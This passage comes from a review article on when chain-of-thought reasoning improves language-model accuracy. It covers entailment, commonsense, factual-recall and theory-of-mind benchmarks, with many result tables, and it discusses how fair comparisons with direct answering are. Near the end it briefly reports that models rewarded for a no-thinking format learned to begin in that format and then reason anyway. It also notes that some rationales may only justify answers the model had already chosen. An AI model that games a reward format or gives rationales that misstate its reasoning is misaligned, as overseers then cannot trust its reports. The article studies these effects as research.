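| e-SNLI | 85.8 | 81.0 | 88.4 |
| RTE | 84.8 | 79.1 | 86.3 |
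| MNLI, matched | 82.7 | 72.0 | 79.5 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 81.5 | 74.0 | 80.5 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 69.1 | 68.8 | 78.5 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 55.8 | 58.9 | 64.5 |

Compared with direct answering, a single chain of thought lowered accuracy by about 5 points on e-SNLI and RTE and by 7 to 11 points on MNLI. The results on ANLI were mixed. Voting raised accuracy above direct answering on e-SNLI and RTE and produced gains of about 9 points on ANLI, but MNLI accuracy remained below direct answering.

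Voting works because the chains for an item vary, so mistakes that appear in only some of them get outvoted. When most chains make the same mistake, voting makes a wrong answer more likely. As an invented example, suppose 60% of a model's chains for an item end on the right label, 25% on one wrong label and 15% on the other. A single sampled chain will be wrong 40% of the time, but a vote over 40 chains will be right about 99% of the time. If only 35% of the chains end on the right label and 55% end on the same wrong one, a single chain will be wrong 65% of the time and the vote about 90% of the time.

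This suggests that much of PaLM's loss on e-SNLI and RTE came from errors that varied from one chain to another. The model's rationales usually led to the right label, but a single one was unreliable. On MNLI, some errors were probably common to most of the chains. The shortfall after voting was 3.2 points on the matched set and 1.0 on the mismatched set. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 items for each set, so a 1-point difference could easily be chance.

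They also tried shuffling the order of the examples 40 times and taking the most common answer. When the model wrote only its most likely rationale for each order, accuracy was 84.2% on e-SNLI and 78.0% on RTE, still below direct answering. When it sampled its rationales instead, accuracy rose to 89.0% and 84.8%. Varying the rationales therefore mattered more than varying the prompt.

A single chain of thought also reduced PaLM's accuracy outside entailment, from 84.1% to 75.6% at judging whether two questions mean the same thing and from 94.6% to 87.8% at judging whether a film review is positive or negative. The loss on RTE was smaller for another OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, whose accuracy fell from 85.2% to 84.1% but rose to 85.6% with voting.

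The question-answering results in the same study help to show when a rationale is useful. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, each with a passage that contains the answer. With the passage in the prompt, the task closely resembles entailment, and a chain of thought lowered PaLM's accuracy from 89.7% to 85.4%. Without the passage, it raised accuracy from 71.3% to 74.2%. PaLM also had to answer HotpotQA and OpenBookQA (elementary science) from memory, and a chain of thought raised its accuracy slightly on both, from 27.1% to 28.9% on HotpotQA (exact matches only) and from 84.4% to 86.4% on OpenBookQA. With voting, PaLM reached 90.6% on BoolQ with the passage, 78.4% without it, 33.8% on HotpotQA and 90.0% on OpenBookQA.

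One BoolQ question asks whether an Oyster card, which pays for transport in London, works at Epsom station. A model without the passage can write that Epsom is in Surrey and outside the Oyster zone before answering no. A model given the passage has less to gain from writing this down and can still make a mistake in doing so. The pattern isn't universal. With a rationale, code-davinci-002 gained 3.6 points on BoolQ without the passage but lost a point on OpenBookQA, falling from 81.4% to 80.4%.

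### Poor examples and memorised answers

Wang and colleagues suspected that the human-written rationales in their prompts were partly to blame. To test this, they had PaLM write many alternative rationales for each example and kept those that led to the correct answer. They replaced one human rationale at a time, leaving the questions and labels unchanged. Accuracy varied substantially with the choice of rationale, and PaLM's often worked better than the human ones.

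The human-written rationales seem to explain the loss on e-SNLI but not the other losses. The fairest comparison is between two of the voting methods, each using 40 prompts and only the most likely chain for each prompt. With human rationales in shuffled order, PaLM scored 84.2% on e-SNLI. With model-written rationales instead, it scored 87.1%, above the 85.8% for direct answering. On RTE, the swap raised accuracy only from 78.0% to 79.1%, far below the direct score of 84.8%. On MNLI it made little difference, with accuracy going from 74.5% to 73.4% on the matched set and from 75.7% to 75.9% on the mismatched set.

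The number and wording of the examples also matter. On the first round of ANLI, a chain of thought lowered PaLM's score by 0.3 points with the standard prompt of six examples, but raised it by 3.7 points with three examples and by 2.9 with nine. Two other ways of phrasing the question produced gains of just under 2 points. A difference of a few points on one entailment benchmark, from one prompt, is therefore weak evidence that rationales help or hurt.

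For MNLI, Wang and colleagues conjectured instead that its questions and answers appeared often in PaLM's training data, so the model could answer from memory and writing a rationale interfered. They did not test this, and their own results don't fit it well. RTE and the sentence pairs in e-SNLI had also been public for years, but voting recovered the losses there. PaLM's direct accuracy was also lower on MNLI than on either of them, although memorised answers should have made it unusually high.

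Recent small models show no sign of having memorised MNLI thoroughly either. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) tested direct answering by five models with between 3 and 9 billion parameters. Scores ranged from 50.4% for Llama 3.2 3B to 80.9% for Gemma 2 9B. They compare these with 91.1% for DeBERTa and 92.2% for T5, two older models fine-tuned for the task. Partial memorisation is still possible. A better test would be whether the loss from a chain of thought disappears on newly written items in the style of MNLI.

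Results from Dikaios and colleagues, who did not test chains of thought, show how much a direct score can depend on the prompt. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many items of a label the model finds with how often it is right when it uses that label. On MNLI, Phi-4 Mini had an F1 of 0.51 with no examples and 0.81 with 15. With one example, it gave nearly every item the same label. A study that compared a chain of thought with one of these weaker direct prompts could find a large gain that more examples would have produced without reasoning.

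### Short inferences and models trained to reason

Most entailment items need only a short inference, which limits what written steps can add. The theory of Nadgir and colleagues also implies that written steps would add little, because a choice among three labels can hardly be split into smaller choices. InstructGPT's results are consistent with this, since written steps helped it on questions that combine two facts and hurt it on e-SNLI.

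Entailment problems in longer or more specialised texts might then show larger gains. *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (Vaddi, 2026) tested nine mostly small models on ContractNLI, where the premise is a contract clause. Average accuracy was 57.0% with direct answering and 65.5% with a chain of thought. Adding three solved examples without reasoning raised accuracy from 57.0% to 60.8%, almost half the gain from a chain of thought.

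However, part of the gain probably does not come from reasoning. Vaddi counted an answer as wrong if the scoring program could not find a valid label in it. One model, Nemotron-9B, averaged only 11.1% with direct answering across ContractNLI and two other legal benchmarks. That is worse than guessing, which suggests the program could not find labels in many of its answers. With a chain of thought, and a limit of 512 tokens instead of 128, it averaged 25.1%. A rationale also does not help with every legal task. On one of the other benchmarks, where the model chooses the correct legal holding from five options, a chain of thought lowered the nine models' average from 53.7% to 37.7%.

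Models trained to reason at length have done better on short inferences. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested seven of them on ChaosNLI, which has labels from 100 people for every item. The items come from MNLI, from SNLI (the source of the sentence pairs in e-SNLI) and from αNLI, which asks which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of observations. The researchers measured each model's preferred answer before and after it reasoned. The table shows averages over the seven models, in percent.

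| Items from | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 66.0 | 76.7 | 7 of 7 |
| αNLI | 81.9 | 87.7 | 7 of 7 |
| MNLI | 64.5 | 64.9 | 2 of 7 |

The gain of almost 11 points on SNLI shows that an explanation can help even when the inference is short. Short inferences may limit the gain, but InstructGPT's 15-point loss on the same kind of sentence pair must also have depended on how well it could write and use an explanation.

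The baseline may make these gains look larger, because models trained to reason before answering had to choose immediately. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored only 43.7% on MNLI before reasoning and 67.2% afterwards. Excluding that model, average accuracy on MNLI fell from 68.0% before reasoning to 64.5% afterwards. The five models that lost accuracy did so even though the comparison probably put direct answering at a disadvantage, so the loss on MNLI seen with PaLM also occurs in later models. These models were given no worked examples with human rationales, which is another reason to doubt that poor examples explain the loss.

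### Labels on which people disagree

Some entailment items have no answer that everyone accepts. Given the premise that a man is holding a guitar, one reader might label "the man is a musician" neutral because anyone can hold a guitar, while another might label it entailment because that is the natural way to picture the scene. A long rationale could lead a model to consider interpretations that most annotators ignored, and so to give a defensible answer that is marked wrong.

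Chen and colleagues used ChaosNLI to compare models' probabilities with the full spread of human labels. They measured the difference with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The divergence was smaller after reasoning in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset, and it often fell even when accuracy fell. On MNLI, for instance, a Qwen3 model's accuracy dropped from 68.8% to 64.4%, while its divergence from the human labels dropped from 0.093 to 0.080.

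When the labels are nearly tied, reasoning can bring a model's probabilities closer to human judgments and still make its top answer wrong. Suppose 50 people label an item neutral, 45 label it entailment and 5 label it contradiction. A model that gives neutral 90% and entailment 10% has the majority answer but greatly understates how divided people are. If reasoning moves it to 47% neutral and 48% entailment, its probabilities are much closer to the human ones, but its top answer is now wrong. This may account for some of the losses on MNLI.

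Disagreement can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy on the SNLI items rose for every model, and people disagreed about those too. Researchers could find out how much disagreement contributes by checking whether the losses on MNLI are concentrated on items where the human vote was close. The averages that Chen and colleagues report don't show this.

They also gave each model the chains of thought that the other models had written. The model that wrote the chain explained 99.5% of the variation in final-answer accuracy on MNLI, and the model that read it explained only 0.1%. The reading model mattered more for the distance from the human labels, explaining 83.3% of the variation, compared with 8.7% for the chain. The chain therefore determined which label received the highest probability, while the division of the remaining probability depended mostly on the model reading it.

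To see when the chain came to determine the models' answers, Chen and colleagues divided each chain into ten parts and asked for an answer after each part. On MNLI, the choice of chain explained only 4.3% of the variation in accuracy after five parts, 38.3% after eight, 65.2% after nine and 99.5% after all ten. On SNLI and αNLI, it already explained 32.4% and 41.7% after five parts. Chen and colleagues point out that chains often end with an explicit conclusion. A model that reads "so the answer is neutral" can copy it without using any of the reasons before it. The models therefore followed the text of the complete chain, but they may not have followed its argument.

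A related problem in clinical entailment is that it isn't always clear that the official label is right. In *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025) wrote 40 items about clinical trials and patients and collected ten answers to each from six models. Mean accuracy was 19.6% with a direct prompt and 22.6% with a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning. Both are well below the 33% expected from random guessing among three labels.

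Nearly all of the 3-point gain came from ten items about cause and effect, on which average accuracy rose from 40% to 52%. On the other three groups of ten, it changed by less than 2 points. Even on the causal items, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 22% to 64% while GPT-4o's fell from 32% to 24%. Jullien and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few items.

One causal item says that 8 of 20 wounds had healed after 14 days of treatment with an antibacterial cream, and the hypothesis is that the cream speeds up healing. Without a comparison group, this result can't show whether it does. One chain of thought gave this reason for answering neutral, and another used the 40% healing rate as support for answering entailment. The paper treats neutral as correct, which follows from its definition of that label. But its template for causal items gives contradiction as the label.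 If the scoring followed the template, a model that reasoned carefully to neutral was marked wrong.

The two prompts also differed less than you would expect from their names, because the direct prompt told the model to end with a label but did not forbid it to reason first. Three of the models, o3, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, normally reason before they answer. Asking them for steps changed their accuracy by −0.5, 5.0 and 0 points respectively.

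Jullien and colleagues read the chains of thought and concluded that many of them explained an answer the model had already chosen. Their evidence was that the rationales often repeated striking details from the question, such as a percentage or a doctor's opinion, without applying the relevant medical principle. But a model could also have reached its answer by relying on those details, in which case the rationale would accurately describe poor reasoning.

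## Does a rationale help on commonsense and factual questions?

An entailment prompt contains the text the model has to judge, but commonsense and factual questions also depend on knowledge that isn't in the prompt. A rationale might help by stating some of that knowledge. Sprague and colleagues found an average gain of only 0.9 points on commonsense benchmarks, but results on other tests range from clear losses to a gain of 50 points.

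### Human and generated explanations for CommonsenseQA

For *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) paid crowd workers to explain the answers to CommonsenseQA questions, and named the collection Common Sense Explanations (CoS-E). Workers saw each question with its options and the correct answer, highlighted the words in the question that justified the answer, and then wrote a short explanation. For example, one question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends. The answer is "have fun", and the explanation is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time.

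They then built CAGE, a system of two models. An early version of GPT learned to write explanations like the human ones, given only the question and options. BERT, a Google model that classifies text, read the question with the generated explanation and chose an option. Most of the experiments used the first version of CommonsenseQA, which has three options per question. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent.

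| Explanations in training | Explanations at test time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 63.8 |
| Human | None | 65.5 |
| Generated | Generated | 72.6 |
| Human | Human | 89.8 |

The 89.8% is little evidence that explaining helps a model find an answer, because the people who wrote those explanations already knew it. The correct answer appeared in 58% of the explanations. BERT scored 84.5% even when it saw the explanation and the options without the question, while people who tried the same thing were right only about 52% of the time. They may have been careless, but BERT had also trained on thousands of these explanations and could have learned clues in their wording that people missed. The explanations did help in ways other than naming an option, since BERT still scored 67.6% with only those that shared no word with any option.

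The generated explanations are a better test, since GPT wrote them without the answer, and they raised accuracy by 8.8 points. But this gain came from adding a second model, which may have contained information that BERT lacked. An explanation that mentions an option also gives BERT a hint from GPT about the answer. The gain disappeared on the final version of CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question. BERT scored 56.7% without explanations and 55.7% with generated ones. One question was where you can store spare linens near your socks. GPT wrote that a dresser drawer is the only place to store linens, but BERT still did not choose "dresser drawers".

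The explanations affected BERT's answers. When Rajani and colleagues rewrote 50 of the explanations to be misleading, BERT's accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, well below the 50% baseline.

### Five tasks under one name

Wei and colleagues tested a single model, which writes its own rationale, on five tasks they grouped as commonsense reasoning. The table gives its accuracy in percent with direct answering and then with a chain of thought.

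| Task | PaLM 540B | text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 78.1 → 79.9 | 79.5 → 73.5 | 82.3 → 77.9 |
| StrategyQA | 68.6 → 77.8 | 65.9 → 65.4 | 67.1 → 73.2 |
| Date understanding | 49.0 → 65.3 | 43.8 → 52.1 | 49.0 → 64.8 |
| Sports understanding | 80.5 → 95.4 | 69.6 → 82.4 | 71.7 → 98.5 |
| SayCan | 80.8 → 91.7 | 81.7 → 87.5 | 85.8 → 88.3 |

(The paper's prose gives 75.6% instead of 77.8% for PaLM on StrategyQA, which would make the gain 7.0 points instead of 9.2.)

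CommonsenseQA is the only task on which two of the three models clearly lost accuracy. All three gained at least 12 points on sports understanding, where the model decides whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

Some of the tasks labelled "commonsense" are very different from one another. Date understanding includes calendar arithmetic. In one item, a concert scheduled for 1 June 1943 has been delayed by a day to today, and the model must give the date ten days ago. SayCan is a kind of planning task, in which the model must produce a sequence of robot actions that carries out an instruction. Its test set has only 120 items. The gains on these two tasks fit the rule that chains of thought help mainly with symbolic problems, but the results on sports understanding and StrategyQA fit it less well.

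### Recalling a fact, joining two, or restating a choice

Three items show what a rationale can do on questions like these.

The StrategyQA question of whether a pear would sink in water depends on a fact the prompt leaves out. In Wei and colleagues' demonstration, the rationale gives the density of a pear as about 0.6 g/cm³, which is less than that of water, and concludes that the pear would float. Once the density is in the text, the model only has to compare two numbers. The figure doesn't have to be accurate, since any value below 1 g/cm³ leads to the same answer.

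One sports question is whether it is plausible that João Moutinho caught a screen pass in the NFC championship. The rationale gives two facts, that Moutinho is a soccer player and that the NFC championship belongs to American football, and neither settles the question alone. Few texts would mention the two together, so a model may be unable to estimate the answer well directly, as with the climate of France's capital in Prystawski and colleagues' example. The facts also have to come before the answer. LaMDA scored 59.5% on sports understanding when it answered directly, 63.0% when it reasoned after answering and 85.8% when it reasoned first.

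The demonstrations for sports items also show a procedure, which is to name the two sports and compare them. This may be why even the smallest PaLM model, which gained nothing on GSM8K, improved from 55.1% to 75.2% on these items.

The third item, from CommonsenseQA, is a question about what a child who wants to play would likely want, with the options "play tag", "breathe" and "fall down". GPT's explanation in CAGE was "Children want to play tag, and they want to play tag with their friends." This is a vacuous rationale, meaning that it only restates the question and an answer as a sentence. It could help BERT by passing on GPT's answer, but it can't help the model that generated it in this way, and it may make that model less accurate. Suppose a model gives "play tag", the correct answer, a probability of 70%. If it answers directly with its most likely option, it is always right. If it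 first samples a sentence that names one of the options and then gives that option as its answer, it will be wrong 30% of the time.

Many CommonsenseQA questions resemble the third item. They list the possible answers, and a model can often pick the best one from a single association, so a rationale adds little.

A gain on these tasks also doesn't show that the facts the model recalled were true. Wei and colleagues checked 50 of LaMDA's correct GSM8K answers and found sound reasoning behind nearly all of them, but they warn that a model is much more likely to reach a right answer through wrong reasoning when it chooses among a few options, as in their commonsense tests.

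### Factual recall with thinking on and off

Questions without answer options are a harder test of recall. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested models on two sets of these, SimpleQA and FRAMES, without access to outside sources. Most SimpleQA questions ask for a single obscure fact, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. FRAMES questions often need several facts. One asks which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died, so the model has to recall that he died in 1973 before it can identify the album.

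The comparison covered six models, each tested with thinking mode at a low setting and with thinking switched off or, for the two GPT-5 models, reduced to a minimum. Most prompts told the model to answer only if it was sure and otherwise to say it didn't know. The table gives the percentage of all questions that each model answered correctly and incorrectly, first without thinking and then with it. The models declined to answer the rest.

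| Model | SimpleQA, correct | SimpleQA, wrong | FRAMES, correct | FRAMES, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 14.6 → 64.9 | 10.4 → 15.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 22.0 → 47.1 | 61.9 → 30.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 16.9 → 32.8 | 25.1 → 25.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 50.4 → 52.8 | 42.0 → 37.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 8.3 → 17.0 | 64.3 → 37.4 |
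| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 8.6 → 18.3 | 37.0 → 34.1 |

GPT-5's gain of 50 points on FRAMES is larger than PaLM's gain on GSM8K, but part of it comes from answering more questions. GPT-5 declined 75% of the questions without thinking and about 20% with thinking. Its accuracy on the questions it answered also rose, from 58% to 81%.

If GPT-5 without thinking had attempted as many FRAMES questions as it did with thinking, and had still got 58% of them right, its accuracy would have been about 47%. By this rough estimate, attempting more questions could account for up to 32 points of the gain, which leaves at least 18 for better answers. Better answers probably contributed more than that, because the questions the model declined were presumably harder than those it attempted.

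By the same calculation, at least 16 points of GPT-5's 21-point gain on SimpleQA come from better answers. This is more surprising, since most SimpleQA questions need only one fact. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model had the information but could not fully use it without reasoning.

Gemini 2.5 Flash shows the opposite case. On SimpleQA, it attempted 42% of the questions without thinking and 71% with it, but the share of its attempts that were right barely changed (30% and 32%). Nearly all of its 9.8-point gain in accuracy could come from attempting more questions, though someone who compared only the accuracies would take it for better recall. The share of all questions it answered wrongly also rose by 19 points.

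Direct answering in this study was also less strict than in most of the earlier comparisons. The prompt called for the answer on a separate line after "Answer:", so even with thinking off, a model could have written out steps above that line. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4 already scored 50.4% on FRAMES without thinking and gained so little from it.

### Why longer thinking stops helping

Once a model was already reasoning before it answered, more reasoning rarely improved recall. Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models at several reasoning settings. o4-mini's reasoning tokens increased more than eightfold while its accuracy hardly changed. On SimpleQA, GPT-5's share of wrong answers was 9 points higher at high effort than at low effort, and gpt-oss-20b's was 25 points higher. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort.

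Its chains of thought suggest how this happens. In one, the model first wrote that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005". It then mentioned the person's CV and a list on a website, neither of which it could look up, and ended up "fairly sure" of 2005, which was wrong.

Voting did not help much either, although it recovered most of PaLM's losses on entailment. Voting over five answers raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy on SimpleQA by about 1 point, and further samples added nothing. It also reduced the number of wrong answers, but mostly because the model declined those questions instead.

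Zhao and colleagues explain the limit with a version of the data processing inequality. Their version allows for facts that the model stored in training. Let c be the question, A the correct answer, M the trained model and Â the model's final answer. If the model uses no outside sources, its reasoning can draw only on c and M, so

I(A;Â|c) ≤ I(A;M|c).

The final answer can't contain more information about the correct one than the model's weights do. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns this into a limit on accuracy. If there are m equally likely answers and information is in bits, then

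probability of error ≥ 1 − (I(A;M|c) + 1) / log₂ m.

For example, if a question has 1,000 possible answers (log₂ m is about 10) and the weights hold 2 bits of information about the right one, the probability of error is at least 1 − 3/10, or 70%. The model's accuracy then can't exceed about 30%, however long it reasons.

This sets a ceiling on accuracy but doesn't show how close direct answers come to it. GPT-5's direct answers on SimpleQA must have been far below the ceiling, because it got twice as many questions right with thinking. Thinking made no real difference to the two Qwen models' accuracy on SimpleQA, as you would expect if they had never learned most of the facts.

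When a model can search for outside information, its reasoning is no longer limited to what it already knows. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini questions about facts that are hard to find. With a search tool, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0%. Without one, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by over 10 percentage points.

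### Newer commonsense tests

A search found no CommonsenseQA scores from 2025 or 2026 with thinking switched on and off, so the nearest evidence comes from other benchmarks. *BrainBench* (2026) compares both modes on several categories of commonsense question. Thinking raised accuracy on questions about social intent by 26.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 33.3 for Claude Opus 4.6, but lowered it in several other categories. The models' answers also varied between runs, so differences in a single category are uncertain.

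Results are less favourable for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses three benchmarks. ToMBench covers a broad range of mental states, and ToMATO asks about the thoughts of people in a conversation. HiToM uses short stories about people who move an object and leave the room. In one story, Sophia puts a green pepper in a blue bottle and leaves, and others then move it twice. A model asked where Sophia thinks the pepper is must ignore everything that happened after she left. The hardest questions involve four levels of belief about belief.

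Two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, can run with thinking on or off, so they give the cleanest comparison. The table shows accuracy in percent, first without thinking and then with it.

| Model | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |

Thinking changed the answers more than an average over these results would show. On the hardest HiToM questions, Qwen3-32B got 107 right with thinking and 97 without, but it got only 58 right in both conditions.

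On HiToM, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 69.3% at the highest. Effort made almost no difference on the other two benchmarks. Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning hurts performance on complex theory-of-mind tasks. They also note that DeepSeek R1's errors on HiToM were concentrated in responses of about 8,000 to 10,000 characters.

A simpler possible explanation is that many of these responses ran out of space before reaching an answer. The researchers limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it. At roughly four to five characters per token, that is about 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English text, the same length at which the errors occurred. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its accuracy on HiToM rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, which fits either explanation. The limit could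 also have affected o3 at high effort, if its hidden reasoning counted towards the total. It is a less likely reason for the losses on ToMATO, where long responses and errors coincided less.

Shorter reasoning did help on HiToM, where asking for a chain of thought raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 66.5% to 72.3% and that of Qwen3-32B with thinking off from 52.5% to 64.7%. Readers of the HiToM stories must carefully track who saw what, so these gains are consistent with Sprague and colleagues' explanation of when written steps help.

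### Does the rule about symbolic problems still hold?

The results on FRAMES do not fit a rule that limits the gain to symbolic problems, but they fit the explanations behind that rule. Writing down "1973" splits the hard task of finding the Pink Floyd album into two easier lookups, which must be done in a fixed order. Five of the six models gained between 8 and 50 points on FRAMES. Models showed no such gain on MuSiQue, whose questions also combine several facts, but in FRAMES the model had to supply the facts itself. PaLM's results on BoolQ with and without the passage showed the same contrast.

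SimpleQA challenges the rule more strongly, because neither the need for several steps nor abstention can fully explain GPT-5's gain on it. GPT-5 mini improved too, giving more right answers although it attempted far fewer questions. The other four models showed little or no sign of better recall. The evidence that thinking helps with single facts therefore comes from two closely related models, and their scores with minimal reasoning may be too low a baseline because both normally reason before they answer.

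Whether a question comes with answer options may also matter more than its subject. Most of the commonsense benchmarks with small gains are multiple-choice, so a model only has to recognise the answer, whereas SimpleQA and FRAMES require it to produce one. Gong and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, because they also ran HiToM without its options. On the same stories, thinking lowered Qwen3-8B's score by about 8 points with the options but raised it by about 12 points without them, from 51.0% to 62.9%. The output limit may have contributed to this difference, if going through up to 15 options made the chains longer.

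## Is the comparison with direct answering fair?

The gain from chain-of-thought is the difference between two scores, and factors other than reasoning can distort either one. For example, Llama 3.1 8B seems to have written out its steps on GSM8K even when the prompt did not ask for them, which made the gain look small. Other flaws make a gain look too large, and a gain measured on a few hundred questions can be mostly chance.

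### Direct answers that contain reasoning

*Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models reason when told not to. It tested six models on two yes-or-no benchmarks (BoolQ and StrategyQA), two multiple-choice benchmarks (MMLU and MMLU-Pro) and two open-ended benchmarks (GSM8K and MATH). Another model, GPT-5.5, judged whether any text before the answer contained a step of inference, such as doing a calculation or eliminating an option. Five people labelled a sample of 600 outputs, and their labels agreed with those from GPT-5.5 an average of 98.8% of the time.

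With thinking switched off, the models still wrote out an inference in 5% of yes-or-no responses, 46% of multiple-choice responses and 99.7% of open-ended ones. Adding an instruction to answer without any reasoning lowered these figures to 0.1%, 5% and 62%.

A stricter method is to write the start of the model's response for it. Lei and colleagues supplied the words "The answer is" and an opening bracket, so that the model had to continue from there. The table gives mean accuracy in percent for the four models they tested this way, three sizes of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. (The middle column follows from the differences they report.)

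| Answer format | Thinking off | Off, with an instruction not to reason | Off, with the answer already begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 83.9 | 83.9 | 74.7 |
| Multiple choice | 77.7 | 72.7 | 59.9 |
| Open-ended | 83.8 | 71.6 | 32.8 |

Suppose these models scored 90% (an invented figure) on the open-ended questions with thinking on. The gain would be 6, 18 or 57 points, depending on which column a researcher called direct answering.

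The last column is also an imperfect baseline. Some responses included working inside the bracket, and others had an empty or unclosed bracket. Lei and colleagues scored only the first bracketed answer, even if the model later corrected it. The 32.8% is therefore probably too low, and the 71.6% is probably too high because so many of those responses contained reasoning.

Models with thinking off still write out reasoning most often on the questions where written steps help most. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B wrote out an inference for 60% of MMLU's science and mathematics questions but only 4% of its humanities questions. Recent comparisons are therefore likely to understate the gain from written steps on arithmetic, but much less likely to understate it on yes-or-no questions, where the models rarely reasoned with thinking off.

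The answer format can also affect how often a model writes out an inference. Lei and colleagues took multiple-choice questions that had numerical answers and rewrote them as yes-or-no questions, which required checking a proposed answer, and as open-ended questions, which required producing one. Qwen3-32B wrote out an inference for 87% of the original questions, 37% of the yes-or-no versions and 90% of the open-ended ones.

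A simple way to discourage reasoning in direct answers is to limit their length. Hoshino, Honda and Zhang (2026), in *Does Self-Consistency Improve the Recall of Encyclopedic Knowledge?*, allowed only 20 tokens for a direct answer. GPT-4o scored 46.9% on GSM8K under this limit and 84.2% with a chain of thought, while GPT-4o mini scored 30.0% and 86.1%. But a short calculation can still fit in 20 tokens, so researchers should also read a sample of the direct answers.

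### One model trained for two modes

Switching thinking on and off in a single model keeps the weights the same, but it may not be a clean test. Developers train the thinking mode to reach correct answers after long reasoning, and they may train the other mode to reply briefly or hardly train it at all. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) ran on/off tests on tasks such as spotting palindromes. They warn that the switch also changes the prompt template, the output length and, for some models, the training data behind the behaviour. They treat the result as a comparison of two settings a user can choose, not as a measure of what the reasoning text does. One of their models, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, kept reasoning even in its "non-thinking" configuration.

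The comparison can be biased in either direction. A model with little training in answering immediately will do badly when made to do so, which makes the gain from chain-of-thought reasoning look too large. This may have happened with gpt-oss-20b on MNLI.

Training on reasoning can also improve a model's answers when thinking is off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) compares three models trained from the same base on 80,000 examples each. One was trained on examples with thinking, one on examples without, and one on a mix. With thinking off, the mixed model was more accurate than the model trained only on examples without thinking, but its answers were much longer. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes the thinking-off mode of released models as "a softened form of thinking".

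Further training can make the comparison less fair. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) discusses earlier work that gave a higher reward to responses in the no-thinking format. Models learned to begin in that format and then reason anyway. According to *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026), much of the improvement from training with thinking off comes from reasoning behaviour that had been part of thinking mode. A shrinking gap between the two modes therefore doesn't show that a model has less need to write out its steps.

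Training separate models from the same base, with and without reasoning examples, gives a cleaner comparison but takes far more compute. An easier check is to report how long the answers are with thinking off.

### Equal computation

A model that writes a 300-token chain of thought makes about 300 more passes through its network than one that answers immediately. Sprague and colleagues noted that a fair test would equalise the computation, but this is difficult because sampling 300 direct answers and taking the most common one will usually just return the answer that was already most probable.

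Researchers can instead insert filler, meaning text that contains no reasoning, before the answer. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that the older models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did equally well with and without it. Filler does help some newer models. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, a string of numbers before an immediate answer raises Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on fairly easy competition mathematics from 45% to 51%. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 points on MMLU and ARC from characters such as spaces and full stops. The stronger models gained less, and more than 64 filler tokens made three of the four models perform much worse.

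Repeating the whole prompt also makes direct answering more accurate. A model processes text from left to right, so it can't use the later words of a question when processing the early ones. If the question is repeated, the model can use the whole first copy when processing each word of the second. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025), repetition improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests without reasoning and lowered it in none. It made little difference when the models could reason. Chain-of-thought prompting may therefore have a smaller advantage over a repeated direct prompt than over an ordinary one.

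Another approach is to shorten the reasoning. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) measured the average length of responses without thinking, then stopped the thinking mode slightly below that length and asked for a final answer. This makes the total lengths similar, but the model without thinking could still write more on hard problems and less on easy ones. The thinking mode had the same limit on every problem and sometimes had to answer from unfinished reasoning.

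How a model uses its tokens also matters. With 16,000 tokens per problem, several parallel chains were about 22% more accurate than one chain that the researchers kept extending, according to *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025). A comparison at a single token budget can therefore favour either method, so reporting accuracy at several budgets is more informative.

### Voting on factual questions

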